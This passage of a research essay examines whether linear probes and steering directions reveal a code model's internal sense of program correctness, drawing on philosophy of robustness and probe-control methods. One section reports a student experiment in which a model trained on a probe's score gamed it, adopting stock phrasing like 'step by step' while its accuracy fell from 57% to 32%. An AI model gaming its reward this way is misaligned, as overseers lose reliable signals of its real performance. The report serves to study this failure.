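The push toward failing programs reduced the number of passing programs by ten, while random pushes of the same length reduced it by at most one. Some of the drop came from code that no longer compiled, but the share of compiling programs that passed also fell, from 15 of 26 to 5 of 16. With the trained direction in the last row, by contrast, few programs compiled, but more than half of those still passed. The probe direction therefore seems to affect something closer to correctness than syntax alone, although these counts are too small for a firm conclusion.

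Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general correctness signal is too coarse to repair a program. One program needs a different loop boundary and another needs a missing update, but a single direction pushes both the same way. Later layers might also undo the change. Under either explanation, the model could still use correctness information.

### Why a good probe can be a poor steering direction

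Some steering tests fail for a simpler reason, which is that the direction was designed for reading. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using truthfulness and sentiment instead of code. They built a series of directions between a covariance-corrected probe and the mean difference:

*v* = (*S* + *λI*)⁻¹ *m*

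As before, *S* is the within-class covariance and *m* is the mean difference. Adding *λI* increases every variance by *λ*. A small *λ* gives a strongly corrected probe, and a very large *λ* gives the mean difference.

They compared all the directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. Otherwise, a direction could look better just because it disturbed the model more.

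The best directions for reading had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For steering, the best directions lay closer to the mean difference in all six combinations of model and concept. On truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect. On sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, but a direction between the two did better than either. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for reading and steering.

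The earlier example of two nearly perpendicular directions shows why this can happen. The average correct program differed from the average incorrect one by (1, 0.1), and the covariance-corrected direction was (1, 100). A push of length 1 along the mean difference changes the two numbers by about 1.00 and 0.10, which is close to the real difference between the classes. The same push along the corrected direction changes them by about 0.01 and 1.00. That change in the second number is about 32 standard deviations, far beyond the range of ordinary programs. The corrected direction separates correct programs from incorrect ones well, but moving an incorrect program's hidden state along it does not produce a correct program's hidden state.

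This matters for a null result in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project for a Stanford course. They studied a half-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A logistic probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted with an AUC of 0.98 whether the model's answer would be correct.

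Steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect on 97 partly written answers. Accuracy was 58% without steering, 52 to 60% with the probe direction and 55 to 64% with random directions. The sampling error of each figure is about 5 points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The steering also used a logistic probe rather than a mean difference, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model uses correctness information. Sadeghi and Becker did not test logistic probes, but logistic probes can resemble covariance-corrected ones.

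The DiffuCoder result is harder to dismiss this way, because Miglani and colleagues steered with a mean difference. But they could still have chosen the wrong layer or strength, and the mean difference may mix correctness with other properties.

### Training a model on its probe's score

Yeung and Ramaswamy also used their probe as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn high scores. Over 100 training steps, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from a less accurate version of the model, the probe score also reached 0.99 and accuracy fell again.

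Training had rewarded whatever the probe responded to, including style. In the second run, every response contained at least three of seven stock features, such as numbered steps or the phrase "step by step". Under ordinary training, only 15% of responses did, and those responses were more often correct. For one puzzle with a target of 25, the model trained on the probe's score proposed (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

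The same probe was useful when the model could not learn to exploit it. Choosing the answer it scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. Training also remained stable when the researchers multiplied the probe's score by that of an exact checker, which scored wrong answers at 0.1 or less. People can therefore benefit from a correctness signal that the model does not use, as long as they don't train the model to maximise it alone.

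The students also argue that training made the probe's direction causal, because steering along it afterwards beat a random direction by 8 points at one strength. But at a higher strength it did 5 points worse than random, and they treated a 7-point gap measured before training as noise. The collapse in accuracy is much larger than these differences and happened in both runs. The experiment shows that a correctness probe can fail badly as a reward, but it was coursework on arithmetic with a very small model, so it doesn't show how a code model would respond.

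### Can later layers decode what a probe can?

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) copy whole hidden states, so they don't have to choose a steering direction. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python programs and asked for the result, which was always a single digit. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe to read the correct digit from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They then copied that hidden state into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but not the program, and let the remaining layers run. If the correct digit was the top prediction, the model's own layers could decode it from that state.

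On average, the probe first succeeded 10.7 layers before both methods did, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. A probe that chooses among ten digits at every layer will sometimes be right by luck, which could exaggerate the gap. But the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row.

For some programs, the probe found the digit but the later layers never decoded it. The researchers took the hidden state from the first layer where the probe succeeded and inserted it into the last few layers of the original run. This produced the correct answer for 22 to 38% of these programs, depending on the task type. In programs the model had already solved, the same procedure left 84 to 100% of the answers correct. Some hidden states therefore contained information that the model could have used but didn't, though finding the right layer required knowing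 the answer.

A program's result is not the same as its correctness, so this doesn't show what happens when a model judges code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges came closer with the six-dimensional part of the hidden state that changes a model's verdict, but that part had no special advantage in predicting whether the program works.

Researchers could use the copying method to test correctness directly, by inserting the hidden state from the end of a program into a prompt that asks whether the program is correct but leaves the program out. If the answers still separated passing from failing programs by the same author, the later layers could decode correctness from that state. Ablating the mean difference before copying would show whether the later layers depend on that direction. Repeating the test with directions from other recipes would show which recipe comes closest to what the model uses.

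## What would agreement between recipes show, and what would it not show?

If several recipes rank the same programs as correct, that is some evidence that they all found one property of the model. The more the recipes differ, the stronger that evidence is. Recipes that share a weakness, such as example programs whose authorship reveals which one is correct, can agree and all be wrong.

### The argument from robustness

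Philosophers of science call a finding robust when several methods that rest on different assumptions support it. Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983) gives the example of a structure in a cell that appears under different kinds of microscope. The microscopes depend on "essentially unrelated chunks of physics", so they are unlikely to produce the same false image, and the better explanation is that the structure is real. William Wimsatt had defended this reasoning in 1981 as a general way to tell real things from artifacts.

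A calculation shows how much agreement can add. Suppose that a correctness direction reflects either a real property of the model or a confound, and that each explanation starts with a probability of 0.5. A recipe succeeds if its direction ranks new programs well above chance. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if the property is real and 0.4 if a confound is at work. After one success, the probability that the property is real is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69. After three independent successes, it is

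0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.4³) = 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.064) = 0.92

Cubing the probabilities is valid only if, under either explanation, one recipe's success doesn't change the others' chances of succeeding. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, make this condition an essential part of what they call conditional probabilistic independence. The table shows how the 0.92 changes when it fails.

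| How the three recipes succeed or fail | All succeed if the property is real | All succeed if a confound is at work | Probability that the property is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Even chance of independent results or one shared result | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Always together | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Together only if a confound is at work | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

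If the recipes share the same contrast pairs and always err together, extra successes leave the probability at 0.69. Even a 50% chance of such dependence keeps it below 0.79, however many recipes agree.

The 0.65 is lower than the probability after a single success. It applies if a confound in the pairs is either strong enough for all three recipes to pick up or too weak for any of them, while each recipe can separately miss a real property. Success with all three recipes is then less likely than success with one if the property is real, but equally likely if a confound is responsible.

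Stegenga and Menon give a more striking example, a murder case in which half the suspects are from La Jolla, California. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair, compared with 40% of the others, and the percentages are the same for type A blood. Learning that the murderer has one of these features raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so learning that the murderer has both lowers the probability to 33%. The hair and blood tests share no important assumptions, so the example shows that using unrelated instruments isn't enough.

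PCA and the mean difference could behave like these clues. In the earlier toy examples with a fixed order within pairs, only the mean difference found a constant correctness gap. But when the correct program was always longer, both methods correctly ranked the pairs used to fit them. If real pairs resembled these examples, success with both methods would suggest that they were detecting program length.

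### Contrast pairs as a shared sample

In the 1950s and 1960s, many methods agreed on a bacterial structure that probably didn't exist, the mesosome. Cell biologists reported seeing it with electron and light microscopes, in bacteria preserved in several ways and apparently in living bacteria too. Biochemists even purified mesosomes to study their function. Most scientists now consider mesosomes artifacts. Stegenga and Menon explain that the observations relied on a shared technique for preparing samples, and that new ways of preserving bacteria helped change scientists' minds.

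But a shared weakness doesn't make the conclusion false. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA could transfer hereditary traits between bacteria. Critics objected that all six came from analyzing the same purified substance, which could have contained up to 5% protein undetected by the chemical tests. The objection was reasonable, but the conclusion turned out to be correct.

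In studies of code, the contrast pairs are the equivalent of the prepared sample. PCA and the mean difference process the pairs differently, so if the two methods agree, the result is less likely to be an accident of the formula. Agreement can't rule out a confound in the pairs, because both methods use the same pairs.

The mutant experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues illustrates this limit. On BigCodeBench, both methods picked canonical solutions over new mutants more than 80% of the time, but neither beat chance on the four candidates. Their agreement was good evidence that the mutant pairs contained a consistent difference, but not that the difference was correctness in general. The researchers use the agreement for the narrower argument that the construction method did not cause that failure, and it supports that argument well.

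Recipes can share assumptions and still be independent. Stegenga and Menon argue that a shared assumption is harmless if it is well established. Every recipe assumes that the software records hidden states accurately, which nobody seriously doubts. Most also assume that a program is correct if it passes its tests, which is sometimes false. The most doubtful assumption is that the correct and incorrect programs in a pair differ mainly in correctness, and changing the formula does not test it.

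A better comparison for the benchmark recipe would be one that uses pairs of passing and failing programs from a single model, since authorship couldn't distinguish the programs in each pair. If the two recipes ranked new programs similarly, authorship would be a less likely explanation for their agreement. Both could still be measuring something else that accompanies correctness, such as how typical the code is.

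Researchers could also measure how often recipes pick up the same confound. They could build pairs in which both programs are correct but one has a planted difference, such as longer variable names, and label that one "correct". If the recipes detect and miss the same planted differences, their agreement should count as little more than one result. Repeating this with many differences would give a measured value to replace the invented 0.4.

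### What disagreement can mean

Stegenga (2009) argues in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that different methods usually give conflicting results, and that scientists have no general way to combine them. In his example, clinical experience suggested that influenza spread mainly by close contact, while mathematical models and a case on a grounded aeroplane suggested that it could travel through the air. Health authorities had to decide which masks hospital staff needed, and British officials appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how they had weighed it. Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several kinds of evidence creates the problem.

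When recipes disagree, the same results can count for or against a real property, depending on how reliable the failed recipe is. Using the numbers from the earlier calculation, if two independent recipes succeed and one fails, the odds become (0.9/0.4)² × (0.1/0.6) = 0.84. The probability that the property is real is then 0.46, slightly lower than before anyone ran the recipes. But if the failed recipe succeeds only half the time when the property is real and 30% of the time when it is not, its failure is weak evidence, and the probability is 0.78.

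The philosopher Allan Franklin recommends resolving such conflicts by collecting more kinds of evidence. Stegenga replies that the new results may also conflict. Another response is to trust the most reliable method. According to Stegenga and Menon, Robert Hudson argued that biologists abandoned the mesosome because they trusted their most reliable method, rather than because several methods converged.

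Researchers who compare probes are in a better position than those who study influenza. They can change one setting at a time and apply every recipe to the same programs, so they can trace a disagreement to the setting that caused it. But they still have to distinguish, as Stegenga does, between inconsistent and incongruous results. Results are inconsistent if they conflict on the same question, as when two recipes choose different programs from the same four candidates. They are incongruous if they are so different in kind that comparing them takes further assumptions. For example, a high AUC for predicting success before a program exists and a low selection accuracy are incongruous, but they don't necessarily conflict.

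Disagreement between recipes on the same question has several possible explanations. The model might have no stable correctness property, in which case the directions should keep changing with each new sample of tasks, even when the samples are large. Or one of the methods could be weak. This can be tested by applying the method to a property that the hidden states almost certainly contain, such as whether a program uses a loop. If it also fails there, its failure on correctness is weak evidence about the model. More examples should help if the problem is noise, but not if the method discards the relevant difference, as centred PCA can.

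The other two explanations are harder to tell apart. Correctness could be spread over several dimensions, or recipes could be finding distinct properties that researchers have given the same name. Suppose a direction fitted on short exercises is (1, 0) and one fitted on library tasks is (0, 1). They are perpendicular, and neither works on the other's programs. If the first coordinate falls when a loop has the wrong boundary and the second falls when a program misuses a library, both directions capture part of correctness. But the vectors would be the same if the second coordinate were instead lower for any program that a language model wrote.

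We could decide between these explanations by changing the programs. With library pairs from a single author, the second direction would still rank the pairs correctly if it detected misused libraries, but its accuracy would fall to chance if it detected authorship. Combining the directions into (1, 1) would not help, because the combined direction would work on both sources in either case.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

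Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to detect probes that succeed by learning the task themselves. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

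A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two accuracies on the real task agreed almost perfectly, but the network's was much weaker evidence that the model contained grammatical information.

The control also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone, as the code studies do, can therefore favour one where the probe can more easily use shortcuts.

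Ribeiro and colleagues cite this work and argue that their probes have little capacity to memorise because each is a single direction. Linearity protects against memorisation less than they suggest, because some direction can almost always split thirty hidden states with thousands of numbers each, whatever their labels. Testing on new tasks protects much better, because a memorised answer for one task doesn't help with another.

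In a simple version of the control for code, researchers would toss a coin for each fitting pair to decide which program to call correct. They would then fit a direction, choose a layer on validation pairs with labels shuffled in the same way, and test on the true labels. A single run could mislead because, with 15 pairs, the coin tosses never cancel out completely. On average, about a fifth of the original mean difference remains, pointing the right way in half the runs and the wrong way in the rest. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, repeated its shuffled control ten times and averaged the results. For code, the range of accuracies over hundreds of shuffles would be more informative than an average, since it would show how often luck alone produces a good score.

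This test would probably confirm that the published accuracies are not due to luck, but it could not show that they reflect correctness. Random labels break the link with authorship as well as the link with correctness, so a direction that tracked only authorship would also pass. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, describes high selectivity as a sign that a model's representation genuinely encodes the target property, which goes too far if the examples contain a confound like authorship.

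A control can target a known confound instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control gave every state at a position the same random label to measure how well a probe could exploit this. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they must have used something besides position.

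The same design would work for authorship if each author had both passing and failing programs. It would not work with the benchmark pairs, because all the benchmark's programs are correct and all the model's programs are incorrect. Shuffling labels among programs by the same author would reproduce the real labels exactly, so the selectivity would be zero by construction.

### Untrained networks

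Another baseline applies the same recipe to a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing about code, but its hidden states still depend on the tokens it receives. If a probe on these states picks the correct program nearly as often as a probe on the trained model, the task requires little of what the trained model has learned.

This comparison would be especially useful for the BigCodeBench results that average over the program. In an untrained network, that average acts largely as a scrambled count of the program's tokens, so a direction could use it to separate out programs that contain many comments or call an unusual library. If selection accuracy stayed near 70% with the untrained network, the signal would largely be in the text. If it fell to 25%, training would matter, but the trained model's signal might still reflect who wrote the program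 rather than whether it has bugs.

The amount of fitting data affects this comparison. Zhang and Bowman (2018), as cited by Hewitt and Liang, found that limiting the number of training examples helped to distinguish trained networks from random ones. A random network can preserve enough information about its input for a probe with plenty of data to learn the task by itself. This is less likely with the code directions, which are fitted on 15 or 46 pairs.

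Testing an untrained network can also correct a misleading result from a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts properties by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests had suggested that the method itself learned little. The researchers question the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags, since the model's representations might help. If only the probe learned the tags, it should learn them equally well from any representations, including those of an untrained network.

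### Measuring a second property on purpose

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske faced a similar problem in 1959. Two questionnaires might agree about people's anxiety because both measure anxiety, or because both measure a willingness to say yes. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each with several methods, and comparing all the correlations in what they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when the measures of different traits use the same method.

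In code, the traits could be correctness and length, and the methods could be two recipes. Recipe A computes a mean difference at the last token, and recipe B computes a PCA direction from activations averaged over the program. Researchers would use each recipe to fit a correctness direction on pairs of equal length and a length direction on pairs of correct programs that differ in length. They would then score new programs in which length and correctness are unrelated, and correlate the scores within each task. The table shows two invented outcomes.

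| Scores compared | Correctness is distinct from length | Both mostly follow length |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness A and correctness B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Length A and length B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correctness A and length A | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Correctness B and length B | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Correctness A and length B | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Correctness B and length A | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The correlation between the recipes on correctness is 0.70 in both outcomes. Only the comparisons with length show that the "correctness" directions in the last column mostly measure something else.

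The matrix can also show a problem with one recipe. If correctness A had a correlation of 0.60 with length A but only 0.10 with length B, recipe A would probably be adding some shared influence to every score it produces. For a recipe that reads the last token, this could be the wording of the program's final line.

Length is easy to measure, but authorship is the more important trait to include. Researchers could fit an authorship direction on pairs of correct programs, one from the benchmark and one from a model. If its scores for the four BigCodeBench candidates closely matched those of the ordinary direction, authorship would plausibly explain much of the ordinary direction's accuracy.

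### Reporting every reasonable recipe

In 2020, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson addressed the related problem of selective reporting, in which a researcher who can analyse the same data in many defensible ways might publish only the most favourable result. Their method, specification-curve analysis, runs all the reasonable analyses and plots the results in order of size, with the choices behind each result marked below it. It then tests whether the whole set of results could plausibly have arisen if there were no effect.

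The August 2026 study by Ribeiro and colleagues comes closest to this design. It reports every configuration in its sweep, including the poor results, but does not test the whole set jointly. A joint test could shuffle the fitting and validation labels many times, rerun all 24 recipes after each shuffle and record their median accuracy. The hidden states would stay the same, so this would take little extra computation.

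The sweep also leaves out some reasonable choices, such as logistic regression, a covariance-corrected probe, and different orders for the programs within PCA's pairs. What counts as reasonable is partly a matter of judgment. Someone who thought it was a mistake to fit with one framing and test with another could drop those recipes and get a different average.

Even on a complete curve, the points are not independent evidence, because all 24 in-distribution recipes for a given model and benchmark use the same programs. A confound could therefore raise every point. The other designs address this problem, but the August study reports no control tasks, shuffled labels, untrained networks or measurements of a second property. Its check on confounds is the experiment with mutants and rewritten mutants.

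### When does a signal count as a representation?

A model could contain a repeatable signal that passes all these tests without representing correctness in a stricter sense. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for representation. A pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Probes mainly test the first criterion, while the second needs causal tests like those in the previous section.

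Error matters here because philosophers want representations to explain failures as well as successes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on Fred Dretske's account of information, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. A theory based on that notion alone could not allow for mistaken representations. For code, the interesting cases are broken programs with high scores. If the model also accepted these programs, but rejected them after researchers lowered the score, the signal would help explain the model's mistakes.

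*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the criterion of misrepresentation, arguing that a test for representation need not require the possibility of error because representing or misrepresenting something does not by itself explain success or failure. For code, this dispute changes little in practice because every correctness direction tested so far gives some broken programs high scores. The harder question is whether the model uses these directions.

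Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for an internal representation of truth to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. The paper is about statements rather than programs, but the requirements carry over fairly well because a model could also be right or wrong about whether a program works.

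They require accuracy only on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. This makes BigCodeBench an odd choice of test, since the models under study rarely solved its tasks. A model might recognise a solution that it couldn't write, but high accuracy on such hard tasks is also a reason to suspect a shortcut. Simple programs that the model can reliably write and explain would give a fairer test.

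Herrmann and Levinstein also warn that many other properties coincide with truth in any usable dataset, such as being easy to verify online. The probes mentioned earlier that failed on negated statements are an example. Adding negations to a set of common facts lowered their accuracy from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. In programs, correctness also coincides with other properties, including authorship and familiarity.

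A coherent representation represents equivalent statements alike and preserves the logical relations between statements. A coherent correctness signal would give similar scores to two programs that behave identically but use different variable names. If only one of two programs is correct, and a change in the task makes only the other correct, the signal's ranking of them should reverse. Ribeiro and colleagues did not check whether individual programs kept their scores after a rewrite.

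Uniformity requires the same representation, read by the same rule, to work across domains. Herrmann and Levinstein specify that if a direction's sign flips with the subject matter, the rule is different. By this standard, the synthetic directions that worked on HumanEval but ranked BigCodeBench programs backwards are not uniform, and neither are directions that work on one benchmark but perform at chance on the other.

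These failures concern particular directions, so a model could still have a uniform representation of correctness that none of the recipes found, and it need not be a single direction. Suppose one dimension is high when a program handles boundary cases correctly, another is high when it uses libraries correctly, and a program is correct only if both are high. The rule "take the lower of the two" would then work for both short exercises and library tasks. A representation could therefore span several dimensions and still be uniform, unlike a collection of unrelated cues that needed a new rule for each benchmark.

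Under Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" requirement, a belief-like representation must guide what the model does, because otherwise it can't help to explain the model's success. The steering experiments on code don't show that the correctness signal meets this requirement. Agreement between recipes can't show it either, because a hundred probes could read the same information from a layer whose correctness signal has no effect on the next token.
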